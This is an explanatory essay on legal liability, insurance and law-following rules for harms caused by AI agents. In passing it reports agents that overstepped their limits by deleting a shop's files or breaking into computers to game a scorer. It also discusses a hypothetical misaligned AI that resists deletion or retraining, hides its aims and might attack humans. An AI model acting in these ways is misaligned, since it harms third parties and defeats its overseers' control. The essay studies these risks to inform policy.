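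When an AI agent chose how to do a task, Yao compares the user to a customer who hires an independent contractor. The customer generally isn't liable for how the contractor does the job. An AI agent can't pay as a contractor would, so Yao looks instead to the developer or deployer that let it take risky steps without confirmation. In the case of Sebastian Heyneman's $31,000 Davos sponsorship, whoever let the agent commit him without a spending limit may be liable. (Heyneman eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.) If he had knowingly given the agent authority to sign contracts, he would share the fault.

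In cases of autonomous drift, Yao treats the user like an employer whose employee has abandoned the job, so the user pays nothing. The developer would be strictly liable for a design defect, because the agent had no mechanism to check whether it was still pursuing the user's goal.

To tell drift from joint planning, a court would look in the log for a chain of steps connecting the user's goal to the harmful act. The agent deleted the shop's files to free up space and speed up the website, so this was joint planning even though nobody had approved the deletion. The company would probably be liable for not making the agent ask before doing something irreversible to another person's data. The restaurant owner would probably not be liable, and the shop owner's own carelessness would reduce his damages.

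Under this classification, most reward hacking would count as joint planning, because agents that cheat or break into computers to reach an assigned goal are usually still pursuing that goal. Their victims would have to show that the developer had failed to put proper limits on the agent, while someone harmed by an agent that had strayed from its goal could rely on strict liability. It is hard to see why the second victim should have the easier claim.

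The difference may be smaller in practice, because courts in many American states require proof of a reasonable safer design before finding a design defective. Yao's approach has the advantage of making that proof fairly easy, since any competent developer can add a confirmation step, while nobody knows how to guarantee alignment.

### When nobody can separate the contributions

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, doubt that courts can sort cases this way. They use "fluid agency" to mean behaviour that is partly random, changes as the system interacts with its user, and adapts to new situations. Over a long project, the user's instructions and the AI's choices influence each other until nobody can say who contributed what. Logs record the system's inputs and outputs, but not how it adapted in between.

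Mukherjee and Chang argue that tort law can usually allocate responsibility if either the user controls what the system does or the manufacturer can foresee how people will use it. Fluid agency weakens both the user's control and the manufacturer's foresight. The nearest human may then take the blame despite having little control, which the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Mukherjee and Chang's example is a Tesla driver who pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter after a fatal crash with Autopilot on. A company may also benefit from an AI system but escape liability, perhaps because its hiring agent gradually learned to discriminate without any manager wanting it to.

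One proposal would place liability on whoever could best have managed the risk beforehand, instead of tracing each party's contribution. In high-risk fields, developers could be strictly liable, and deployers would also have wider liability. Companies that could prove they had tested and monitored a system well might pay less. For common, less serious harms, a fund could compensate victims without proof of fault, as the American programme for vaccine injuries does. Users would still be liable in negligence for foreseeable misuse.

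If an agent departed from its instructions in a high-risk field, the developer and the deploying organisation would therefore pay, whether or not the agent was still pursuing the user's goal. This is better for victims than Yao's approach. But the developer and deployer would still have to divide the damages, and some businesses are hard to classify. The restaurant owner, for example, could count as an ordinary user or as a business that deployed an agent on a shared server.

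Mukherjee and Chang also seem to overstate how often contributions are impossible to separate. The log would show that the restaurant owner asked for a faster website and that the agent deleted the files. A court could then ask who should have prevented this, without working out where every idea came from. Their argument is more persuasive when a chatbot has talked to a vulnerable user for months, as in *Garcia*, because each side's messages may have influenced the other's.

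### Colorado's rule

A Colorado act approved in May 2026 covers cases where an automated system materially influences an important decision about someone, such as whether to hire them, and that person sues for discrimination under state law. The court must divide fault between the system's developer and deployer according to their relative fault. The rule applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It does not create joint and several liability, except to the extent that existing law allows it. The act also creates no new private right to sue, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

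A developer is liable under this rule only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or agreed to by contract. This condition is about how the system was used, so a developer that sold an agent for screening job applicants could not escape liability merely because it never intended the agent to discriminate. If an employer instead used a coding agent to choose between applicants, the developer would probably not be liable under the rule, though other state laws might still apply.

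The rule gives companies more certainty, but it would not help the shop owner or Hugging Face, because neither was a victim of discrimination. Juries would also still have to decide what relative fault means when a system learned to discriminate from both the developer's training data and the employer's records.

### Moving the loss by contract

Companies can also decide in advance who will bear a loss. Software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability, and some require the customer to indemnify the supplier, which means covering what the supplier has to pay other people. Suppose the editor had agreed to this when he signed up for the AI service. Under the division that put 45% of the fault on him, the company would pay the author its $30,000 and then claim that money from the editor, raising his total bill from $45,000 to $75,000.

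The author would receive the same amount, because a contract between two other parties does not limit his claim. If the editor had no money, the indemnity would be worthless to the company. Joint and several liability would therefore give AI companies a reason to care whether their customers are insured.

Contract terms are a bigger obstacle when the user is the victim. A business that loses data because of an agent may have agreed to accept only a refund of its subscription. The law limits such terms, especially for serious harm. California courts generally refuse to enforce a release from liability for future gross negligence, and English law does not let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Under the EU's product liability directive, a company cannot use a contract to escape its liability to the injured person.

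Colorado's act also restricts contracts between companies. It voids any indemnity that would protect a developer or deployer from paying for its own part in unlawful discrimination. The act makes an exception for a developer that made the required disclosures and whose customer used the system in a way the developer had not intended. Developers and deployers may still buy insurance. Without a rule like this, a large developer could use its bargaining power to make small employers pay for its mistakes, and dividing the fault in court would have little effect.

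A software setting can have an effect similar to that of a contract. Yao thinks that a user who knowingly switches an agent to an autonomous mode, after a clear and specific warning, may deserve a larger share of the fault. Unlike an indemnity, this could change how much the user owes an injured stranger. Courts should be careful about giving such warnings weight, because people who see the same warning twenty times a day soon stop reading it, and a company could design its warnings mainly to create evidence against its users.

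## Does the threat of damages make companies careful, and does it reach catastrophes?

The economic case for liability assumes that companies will try harder to prevent accidents if they expect to pay for them. Researchers have tested this assumption on doctors, drivers and makers of medical devices, with mixed results. Even if it holds for AI companies, none of them could pay for a large enough disaster, so the threat of damages is weakest for the largest disasters.

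### Doctors and drivers

Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped the damages that patients could win for pain, suffering and other non-financial losses caused by malpractice. If liability makes doctors and hospitals careful, patients in those states should have come to more harm after the caps. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, compared how patient harm changed in those states with how it changed in 26 states that adopted no cap in those years. Comparing changes allows for trends that affected hospitals everywhere and for constant differences between states.

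Zabinski and Black used hospital billing records to count 22 kinds of largely preventable harm, such as objects left inside patients after surgery. These became 16% more common after the caps, while malpractice payouts per doctor fell by 31%, according to Needleman (2022), in *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses*. Zabinski and Black accept that something else might have changed in the same five states. The effect is also surprisingly large. Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed an early draft in the online law journal Jotwell, pointed out that only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, that insurance usually pays, and that a doctor's premiums rarely depend on the doctor's own record.

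Most other studies have found no such effect. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 of them. Of the 20 that looked at deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with the risk of liability and five found limited evidence of one. Needleman replies that many of the studies were too small to detect a modest effect, and that nearly all the estimates for tort reforms pointed towards deterrence. Zabinski and Black's draft also found that the extra mistakes were rarely fatal and built up gradually, so a study of deaths soon after a reform would miss them. Liability probably makes hospitals somewhat more careful, but the evidence is far from conclusive.

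The threat of damages can also make doctors do more without helping anyone. Active-duty members of the US armed forces cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but their families can, as can service members sent to civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber (2019) used these differences, and the closure of some base hospitals, to estimate the effect of immunity. Spending on inpatient care was about 5% lower for patients who could not sue. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) adds that these patients had 22% less diagnostic testing, with no evidence of worse outcomes. Military doctors are more often salaried and their patients are healthier than most, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. But they suggest that people who fear lawsuits may choose precautions because they would look good in court, even when others would work better.

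Car insurance provides another test. From 1971, some American states adopted no-fault systems, in which drivers' own insurers pay for their injuries and victims can sue only over more serious ones. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) covers all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, and estimates that limiting lawsuits raised road deaths by about 6%. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether no-fault laws increased deaths, reduced them or had no effect, but they had not separated the effect of these laws from that of compulsory insurance, which most of these states introduced at the same time. Even a small effect of liability is notable here, because drivers already have a strong reason to avoid crashes that could kill them.

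Rubin and Shepherd, however, linked American tort reforms between 1981 and 2000 to an estimated 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, not counting road accidents. The reforms they linked to fewer deaths included a higher standard of proof for punitive damages. They argue that lower liability costs make medicines and safety equipment cheaper, and that people who expect less compensation may take more care themselves. Limiting liability for an AI system that helps doctors find cancers could likewise save lives, though it is hard to see how this reasoning would apply to a system that breaks into a stranger's server.

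### Medical devices

The best evidence on whether liability discourages innovation comes from medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. DuPont and other suppliers began withdrawing from the implant market, which was a small part of their business. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) found that patenting of other implants fell by 36% compared with other medical devices, while the suppliers' own innovation hardly changed. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered gradually four to five years later.

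Galasso and Luo think the same thing could happen in AI, where a few large companies supply general-purpose models to many small ones. A developer facing large claims over a start-up's medical chatbot might stop selling to medical start-ups. This is a good reason to be careful about making developers pay whenever a customer cannot, but it is a weaker objection to liability for agents that a developer runs itself.

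When patients sue the maker of the device, the damage to innovation seems smaller. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. Defending a major group of lawsuits took a company about seven years on average, and during that time it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product of the same type. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, other types of product were unaffected, and the company's patenting did not slow down. Devices introduced during and after the litigation were also safer. A seven-year slowdown would matter much more in AI, where a model can be out of date within months, but delaying the riskiest systems may be one purpose of liability.

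### What carries over to AI companies

There seem to be no comparable studies of AI companies. In some ways, these companies should respond to liability more strongly than doctors do. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (Sage and Underhill, 2020) notes that doctors tend to have an incomplete understanding of the law and do not respond to actual differences in their liability. An AI company has lawyers to explain its legal risks, and a single decision about a model can affect millions of people.

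Liability should also matter most when a company has little other reason to be careful. Customers will leave a developer whose chatbot keeps inventing facts, so the developer has a commercial reason to fix the problem. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that this pressure does much less to prevent rare disasters, particularly when most of the victims are not the developer's customers. Hugging Face, for example, could not protect itself from OpenAI's agents by switching to another developer.

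But hospitals knew how to avoid most of the mistakes in these studies. A surgical team can count its sponges, for example, but nobody has an equally dependable way to align an AI model. Liability can encourage a company to look for one, or to wait until one exists, but none of these studies tested whether it would. They also dealt with fairly common accidents, which companies and courts can learn from.

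The chatbot cases are the closest thing to direct evidence. In the autumn of 2025, after families sued over teenagers' suicides, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT, and Character Technologies stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The lawsuits probably contributed, though regulators and journalists were also pressing both companies to act. But the companies were responding to deaths that had already happened, and to prevent a catastrophe they would have to act before the first one.

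### Harm that nobody traces

Suppose an AI agent steals $1 million from each of four strangers and hides the thefts so well that only one victim traces the loss to the company running the agent. The company pays $1 million in damages for $4 million of harm. If a $2 million safeguard would have prevented all four thefts, the company saved money by not using it.

To give the company the right incentive, a court would have to award the one successful claimant $4 million. In general, if victims trace harm to its source with probability *p*, damages must be 1/*p* times the loss. Some American judges have accepted this reasoning. In *Mathias v. Accor* (2003), a motel had knowingly rented out rooms infested with bedbugs. Judge Posner's court upheld punitive damages of $186,000 for each of two guests, on top of $5,000 each in compensation, partly because such conduct often goes undetected or unpunished.

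The multiplier can be very large. If 2% of negligently injured patients sue and one in six of them gets nothing, as Engstrom says of meritorious claims, only about one victim in 60 is paid. Damages would then have to be 60 times the loss, or somewhat less if the worst injured are the most likely to sue. The multiplier is also hard to calculate, because a court cannot count the harms that nobody traced. And the company can influence *p*. If it stops keeping logs, the share of harm traced to it may fall from a quarter to a tenth. That would raise the right multiplier from four to ten and remove the evidence a court would need to calculate it.

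Some harm never leads to a lawsuit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. If a million people each lose $20 because AI agents manipulated prices, hardly any will hire a lawyer. A class action can combine such claims, but only if somebody notices the loss.

### Losses larger than the company

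A company is judgment-proof if its assets and insurance can't cover the damages it owes. Suppose a company has $20 billion in assets and its AI system causes a disaster costing $10 trillion. The company would lose everything but pay for only 0.2% of the harm, and the victims would bear almost all the rest.

This weakens the company's incentive to be careful long before any disaster. If the chance of the disaster is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is $100 million, but the company's expected loss is only $200,000. Halving the risk would be worth $50 million to society but only $100,000 to the company, so the company would have no financial reason to spend even $1 million to do so. Once a loss is big enough to bankrupt the company, a bigger one costs its owners nothing more, so they lose as much in a $20 billion accident as in a $10 trillion one.

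The larger the disaster, the more AI companies would be judgment-proof. Trout considered a liability of $20 billion, which he thinks is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. On 2025 figures, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could have paid this, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Many start-ups could not, and he was unsure about OpenAI, which was losing billions a year but might have been able to raise the money. At $10 trillion these differences hardly matter, because even a company with $500 billion could pay only 5% of the loss.

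Trout, who works for a firm that insures AI risks, had expected this to be the industry's main problem but concluded that competition mattered more. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. Leaders who believe that the winner of the race will shape humanity's future may accept a risk of bankruptcy, just as they accept the risk of falling behind. This is a serious problem for any deterrent based on money. But those leaders depend on investors, lenders and insurers, many of whom care mainly about being paid.

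### Harm that leaves no court

In his interview with AXRP, Weil describes three kinds of harm that damages cannot compensate. Some harms are too expensive for any company or insurer to cover. Others would disrupt society so badly that courts would stop working. The worst is human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

A company's leaders would also die in such a catastrophe, so they have some reason to avoid it even without the law. Weil replies that the risk to them is far smaller than the risk to everyone else combined. He imagines a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one in a million chance of destroying the world. The expected profit is $50 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of a rule, which would make eight billion lives worth $80,000 trillion. A one in a million chance of losing them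 is an expected loss of $80 billion, without counting future generations. The gamble could look very attractive to the company even though it is bad for the world.

### Weil's punitive damages

Since nobody can collect damages after such a catastrophe, Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes making companies pay for the risk earlier. When an AI system causes an accident that the company can pay for, the court would consider how much worse the accident could have been and add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the company took.

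Suppose a developer runs agents with weak security, and one of them gets into a hospital group's computers and does $50 million of damage. The same weak security also created a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, which is $100 million of expected harm. If the chance of an accident like the one at the hospitals was 1 in 50, the punitive damages should be $100 million divided by 1/50, or $5 billion. A developer deciding whether to run the agents would then face a 1 in 50 chance of paying $5 billion, an expected cost of exactly $100 million. It would have the same financial reason to reduce the risk as if it could pay for the disaster itself. (Strictly, the court should leave out the $20 billion that the company could pay after a disaster, but this reduces the award by only 0.2%.)

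The proposal works only if smaller accidents are reasonably likely. The rarer they are, the larger each award has to be, but a company with $20 billion cannot pay more than that. The table leaves out the compensation owed for the smaller accident itself.

| Chance of a smaller accident | Punitive damages needed | Most the company can pay | Share of the $100 million risk it bears |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
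| 1 in 50 | $5 billion | $20 billion | 100% |
| 1 in 200 | $20 billion | $20 billion | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | $20 billion | 20% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | $20 billion | 2% |

A $5 billion award would also be a windfall for the hospitals. Weil suggests putting part of the money into a fund for AI safety, and some American states already take a share of punitive damages.

### Can juries estimate tiny probabilities?

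The award depends heavily on the chance of disaster, which nobody knows. If the jury thought the chance was 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, it would award $50 billion instead of $5 billion. Experts' estimates of such risks differ by much more than a factor of ten.

Weil answers on AXRP that juries already put a price on pain and suffering, which is also hard to measure, and that they can listen to experts from both sides. They would have to decide what risk the developer should have seen in the particular system when it chose to run it, not the chance that AI will destroy humanity. The way the system failed would be useful evidence. He also argues that juries need not be accurate in each case, because companies will still expect to pay roughly the right amount on average if the errors are not biased in one direction.

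This is true only if the company can pay the larger awards. Suppose nine juries in ten award no punitive damages and the tenth awards $50 billion. The average award is $5 billion, which is the right amount, but a company with only $20 billion would pay an average of $2 billion. Its incentive is 60% too small, even though the juries are unbiased. Real juries may well be biased too. Galasso and Luo cite research on hindsight, which suggests that people who know about an injury tend to think somebody should have anticipated it.

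A fixed formula would reduce the guesswork. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed one in which damages rise steeply with the number of items an incident matches on a checklist of ways AI could become uncontrollable. Weil thinks that many of the items are matters of degree, so juries would still need to use judgement, and that the formula would only loosely follow the risk. He would accept a formula written into a statute if its inputs were easy enough to estimate, but he said in 2024 that nobody had such a formula yet.

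### Would the Constitution allow it?

American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or similar misconduct. Weil's proposal would require removing this condition, because a developer can create a catastrophic risk while being merely careless, or even careful. It would also have to overcome the US Supreme Court's due process limits on punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court overturned a punitive award of $145 million to a couple who had been awarded $1 million in compensation, and said that few punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. In the hospital example, punitive damages are 100 times the compensation.

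Weil could point to *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld punitive damages 526 times as large as the actual loss. Several of the justices thought it fair to consider how much harm the defendant's scheme could have done if it had succeeded. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit, and said that the relevant potential harm was harm to the claimant. Nearly all the harm from a $10 trillion disaster would fall on victims other than the hospitals, so this ruling is probably the most serious legal obstacle to his proposal.

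A legislature could drop the recklessness requirement, but it would still be bound by the Supreme Court's due process rulings. It might have more success with a separate civil penalty, closer to a fine than to tort law, that is payable to the state and based on the risk to the public. The state would not be claiming to be the only victim, so the due process objection might be weaker.

The proposal would also be hard to adopt elsewhere. English courts award punitive damages only in a few situations, such as when a defendant has calculated that it will earn more from a wrong than it would have to pay in compensation. German courts do not award them at all.

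### Fixing only the small accidents

A company could also avoid punitive damages without making a catastrophe less likely. In the hospital example, the developer might spend $1 million to block its agents from every hospital network. If all the smaller accidents would have happened at hospitals, its expected punitive damages would fall from $100 million to nothing. But its security would still be weak, and the chance of disaster would still be 1 in 100,000. Everybody else would also get less warning, because there would be fewer small accidents.

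Weil told AXRP that courts should base punitive damages on how far costly measures to prevent the accident that happened would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. The award should be small if a simple block was enough to protect the hospitals, but large if the best protection was better security for all the agents, because the threat of a large award would encourage that precaution.

This would keep companies from wasting money on narrow fixes, but it would not create an incentive where none exists. If every small accident has its own cheap fix, no award will be large, and nobody will pay for the risk that remains. And a misaligned system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist being shut down would give claimants nothing to sue over until it was too late. Punitive damages therefore suit careless systems that fail often and visibly better than systems that hide their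 aims.

### What insurers can add

Liability insurance pays the damages a company owes to other people. This helps victims, but a company that no longer has to pay for its accidents may become less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Cohen and Dehejia found signs of this in states that made car insurance compulsory, where fewer drivers were uninsured but more people died on the roads.

An insurer can counteract this by inspecting the company, charging more for risky behaviour or refusing to cover it. Weil values insurance mainly because it brings in a more cautious party. A chief executive who thinks catastrophic AI risk is nonsense will not fear damages for it, but would still have to persuade an insurer to sell the company a policy. Weil suggests that a regulator could decide how much cover a system needs and leave insurers to set the price. As Trout describes it, Weil would also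 prefer the cover to start only when the company's own assets have run out. The company would still lose everything first, so the insurance would hardly weaken its incentive to be careful.

Insurers are moving away from AI risks. ISO, part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that many American insurers use, and it now offers three exclusions for generative AI. According to Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel, from a company's general liability policy. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for products and completed work. An insurance lawyer told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators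 for permission to use the exclusions. By November, Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported that exclusions were also spreading through policies that cover professional mistakes, and that most businesses had not checked their cover.

Many other policies do not mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, says this could lead to disputes over claims. American courts tend to interpret ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, so some businesses have cover that their insurers never meant to sell. But Trout notes that almost every policy excludes war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and limits the payout on each claim. Catastrophes were therefore largely uninsured even before the new exclusions.

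An insurance exclusion can make a rich company more careful, since it will have to pay for accidents itself. But it does little to make a poor company more careful, and it leaves that company's victims with less to collect. This is the best argument for making insurance compulsory, at least for small companies with powerful systems.

Trout would require only a few major developers to insure, and only against catastrophes. He worries that a general duty to insure against everyday AI accidents would make companies buy cover for harms that markets and ordinary liability already handle. Ideally, the developers would use a single insurer that they owned together. It would specialise in catastrophic risk and would not have to cut prices or skip inspections to win customers from rivals. As co-owners, the developers would also each have a reason to care how safely the others behaved. Trout would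 not let a developer meet the requirement with its own insurance company, because no outsider would then be checking the risk.

However, the developers would own the insurer and might prefer it to be lenient. Pricing would also be difficult, because insurers normally rely on past losses and there has never been an AI catastrophe. Even compulsory insurance would leave most of a very large loss unpaid. A company with $20 billion in assets and $20 billion of cover could pay 0.4% of a $10 trillion loss. All American property and casualty insurers together could not cover that loss either, since Trout puts their combined surplus, the money they hold beyond what they expect to pay out, at about $1.1 trillion.

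### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when companies would not build nuclear power stations without protection against unlimited claims. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited their liability and required them to carry insurance. Today the operator of each large site buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $160 million for each of its reactors, for a total of roughly $16 billion including the insurance. Above that amount the operators owe nothing, and Congress has promised to decide what else to do for the victims. In a serious accident the operators also give up most of their usual defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

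Two parts of the scheme could suit AI. First, each operator may have to pay for another's accident, so all of them have a reason to want high standards across the industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants. Second, victims know whom to claim from, however many suppliers and contractors were involved. Trout has proposed something similar for certain AI catastrophes, with strict but limited liability that falls only on the developer.

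The cap is harder to defend. By capping what a company owes at a fixed amount, Congress deliberately gives it the same weak incentives as a company that has run out of money. Close government supervision makes up for some of this in nuclear power. About 95 American reactors also share the cost, and engineers have studied their designs for decades. Five AI developers would each have to promise more than $3 billion to create a pool of the same size, and their models change every few months.

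Removing the cap doesn't solve the problem either. Japanese law did not limit the liability of the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant, but required only ¥120 billion of insurance or similar cover for the site. After the 2011 disaster, compensation passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much. The government had to provide the money and took control of the company to keep it from collapsing.

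### Government as the last insurer

Governments tend to pay for the largest disasters whether or not they agreed to in advance. If AI companies expect this, they have even less reason to be careful. Trout therefore suggests that the government openly insure the risks that private insurers cannot cover, and charge for it. In the earlier example, the developer would pay a premium of $100 million, equal to the expected harm, before running its agents. Nobody would be left to compensate after extinction, so the premium for that risk would in effect be a tax on it, and the government could spend the money on safety research.

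A premium would apply even to a system that had never visibly failed, including one that was hiding its aims, whereas punitive damages depend on smaller accidents. If developers could lower the premium by making their systems safer, they would also have a reason to do so straight away.

But the government would have to estimate the risk before anything had gone wrong, with less information than a jury would have after an accident. Weil thinks this is the main weakness of taxing AI risk. A carbon tax works because every tonne does about the same damage, while two AI models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. A flat charge would raise money without rewarding the more careful developer.

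The government would also face political pressure to charge too little. The American government shares insurers' losses from major terrorist attacks but charges them nothing in advance. Its flood insurance programme undercharged many homeowners for years, and in 2017 Congress cancelled $16 billion of the programme's debt. If the government insured AI catastrophes on similar terms, it would be subsidising companies' risk-taking.

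## Could the AI system itself be made to answer to the law?

Damages, insurance and government premiums all put pressure on the people and companies behind an AI system. Some scholars would also apply the law to the system itself. Legislators could give AI agents legal duties and require developers to build agents that obey those duties. They could also make AI systems legal persons, with property that a court could take away. Legislators could adopt either measure without the other.

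### Duties without rights

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes jobs should refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would be bad for their users. For example, a henchman would break into a rival's computers if nobody was likely to find out.

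Current models can already read laws and court decisions, so engineers would not have to translate statutes into code. The most important laws for the agent to obey are the core of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law. It would not have to obey every law perfectly, and it could sometimes take a legal risk, as people do when the law is unclear.

At present an AI agent cannot break the law, because it has no legal duties. *Law-Following AI* proposes making it a "legal actor", which has duties but not necessarily rights. The law already separates the two for children, who have rights but fewer duties than adults. We blame a stabbing on the attacker rather than the knife, but if a knife could detect an attempted murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

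Many legal duties depend on a state of mind. Courts could attribute intent to an AI agent without making it a person, as Gervais and Nay propose. A simpler option is a separate code for AI agents that leaves out state of mind. Under that code, an agent would break the rule against deceptive business practices by making a false statement to obtain someone's property, whether or not it "knew" the statement was false. That seems sensible, since the aim is to prevent the conduct rather than to decide whether the agent deserves blame.

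### Who would enforce the duties?

An agent with no money cannot pay damages, so enforcement would still fall mainly on people. A legislature could penalise anyone who knowingly used an agent that was not law-following, or make its developer pay for the harm it caused. Critics say that giving duties to software would free its makers from responsibility. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the makers would have their own duty to ensure that the agent obeys the law.

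They do not want to rely only on liability after the event, because an agent's illegal conduct may be hard to detect, causation may be hard to prove, and the company may be unable to pay. Government is the hardest case because the law often protects the state and its officials from lawsuits.

Suppose a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. He can sue the warden under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay on her behalf even if he cannot sue the state directly. If an AI agent running the prison did the same, he could not sue the agent, because it is not a person, and the state would still be immune. He might sue the official who installed the agent, but he would have to prove that the official was personally at fault.

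For jobs like this, *Law-Following AI* would require an agent to pass a test before anyone could deploy it. The paper is more tentative about private companies, where an approval system could slow innovation. A milder rule would require developers to publish which laws their agents are instructed to follow and how reliably they follow them. Courts could also let people cancel contracts that a henchman had tricked them into, and manufacturers could design chips that run only certified agents.

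Building a law-following agent is partly an alignment task, because a developer that cannot reliably make an agent do what its user wants cannot reliably make it obey the law either. Aligning an agent with its user is not enough, since an agent perfectly aligned with a criminal would help the criminal break the law. Law has advantages over a developer's own ethical views as a target for alignment, because elected legislators made much of it and courts can settle disputes about what it means. Although law is the clearer target, aligning an agent with it is not necessarily easier.

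The proposed test has a similar weakness. Since a model's behavior does not always match its answers about what it would do, an examiner would have to watch an agent work, preferably without the agent detecting the test. Even then, some agents would pass and later break the law, so victims would still need someone to sue.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask what the law could do if alignment fails. They consider a misaligned AI system of roughly human ability, which might escape human control but would run a serious risk in a fight. Its owner can legally delete or retrain it, and has reason to because a better-aligned replacement would be worth more. The system cannot achieve its goal if it is deleted, so it has a reason to strike first.

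They model this as a game between two players, humans and AIs. A human attack includes shutting the system down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

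If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both held back.

Threatening the AI with penalties does not help, because it already expects to lose everything. A right not to be deleted might help a little. In one version of the game, humans exploit the AI but treat it well enough that its payoff is 1,500 if it obeys and 1,000 if it fights. Humans then get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

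But this depends heavily on the numbers. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000, which is impossible because the two shares would total more than 4,000. The AI might also doubt the promise, since humans would always gain by breaking it.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue in tort. A system might agree to design a vaccine in return for computing time. Whoever received their side of the bargain first could then refuse to perform, but an enforceable contract would let the other side sue, so both would do better by performing. Property rights would stop others from confiscating what the system earns, and tort rights would stop them from extorting those earnings by threatening to destroy the system.

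A contract not to attack would be worthless, because the winner of the war would leave no court to enforce it. Courts can enforce small trades, however. After 1,667 of them, each side has 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a successful surprise attack, so both do better by keeping the peace.

The system would not get every human right. Salib and Goldstein oppose rights to reproduce, to improve itself or to keep its activities private, because these could quickly make it too powerful. It could also have duties, such as not buying weapons. Having some rights would give it something to lose, so penalties could deter it. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty on how much closer a breach brought the system to escaping control, even if the breach had harmed nobody yet. This resembles Weil's punitive damages, except that the AI system would pay.

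### What the game assumes

Even with contracts, the game does not guarantee peace, because a side that expects the other to attack still does best by attacking first. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and argue that granting the rights would signal that humans intended to cooperate.

The value of 1,667 trades also depends on how heavily the AI discounts future gains. Suppose that before each new trade there is a 0.1% chance that trading will end, perhaps because a company replaces the model. The total expected value of trading is then only 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, which is less than the AI would gain by attacking at the start. Trading is worth more than attacking only if the chance is below 0.06%. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but if the discount is large enough, no number of trades is enough. Their figures are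 only illustrative, but AI companies do replace their models every few months.

Another assumption is that an attacker gives up everything it earned earlier. But it might keep its profits, so it would weigh an attack only against the trades still to come. A system could trade peacefully for years, grow powerful and then attack. Salib and Goldstein think it would have to be extremely powerful before attacking became worthwhile. Even a system that did everything better than people might leave them to maintain its data centres while it concentrated on more valuable work. This reason to keep trading disappears if the system needs something that people need to survive, such as energy, and would rather have all of it.

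Most importantly, the system must have goals that trade can serve. It does not need to be conscious, but it must plan ahead, respond to incentives and seek resources. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to make their answers look honest to a scorer, so a bank account would have been of little use to them unless the money could buy that result. A system whose goal was to remove humans from power could not be paid to give up that goal.

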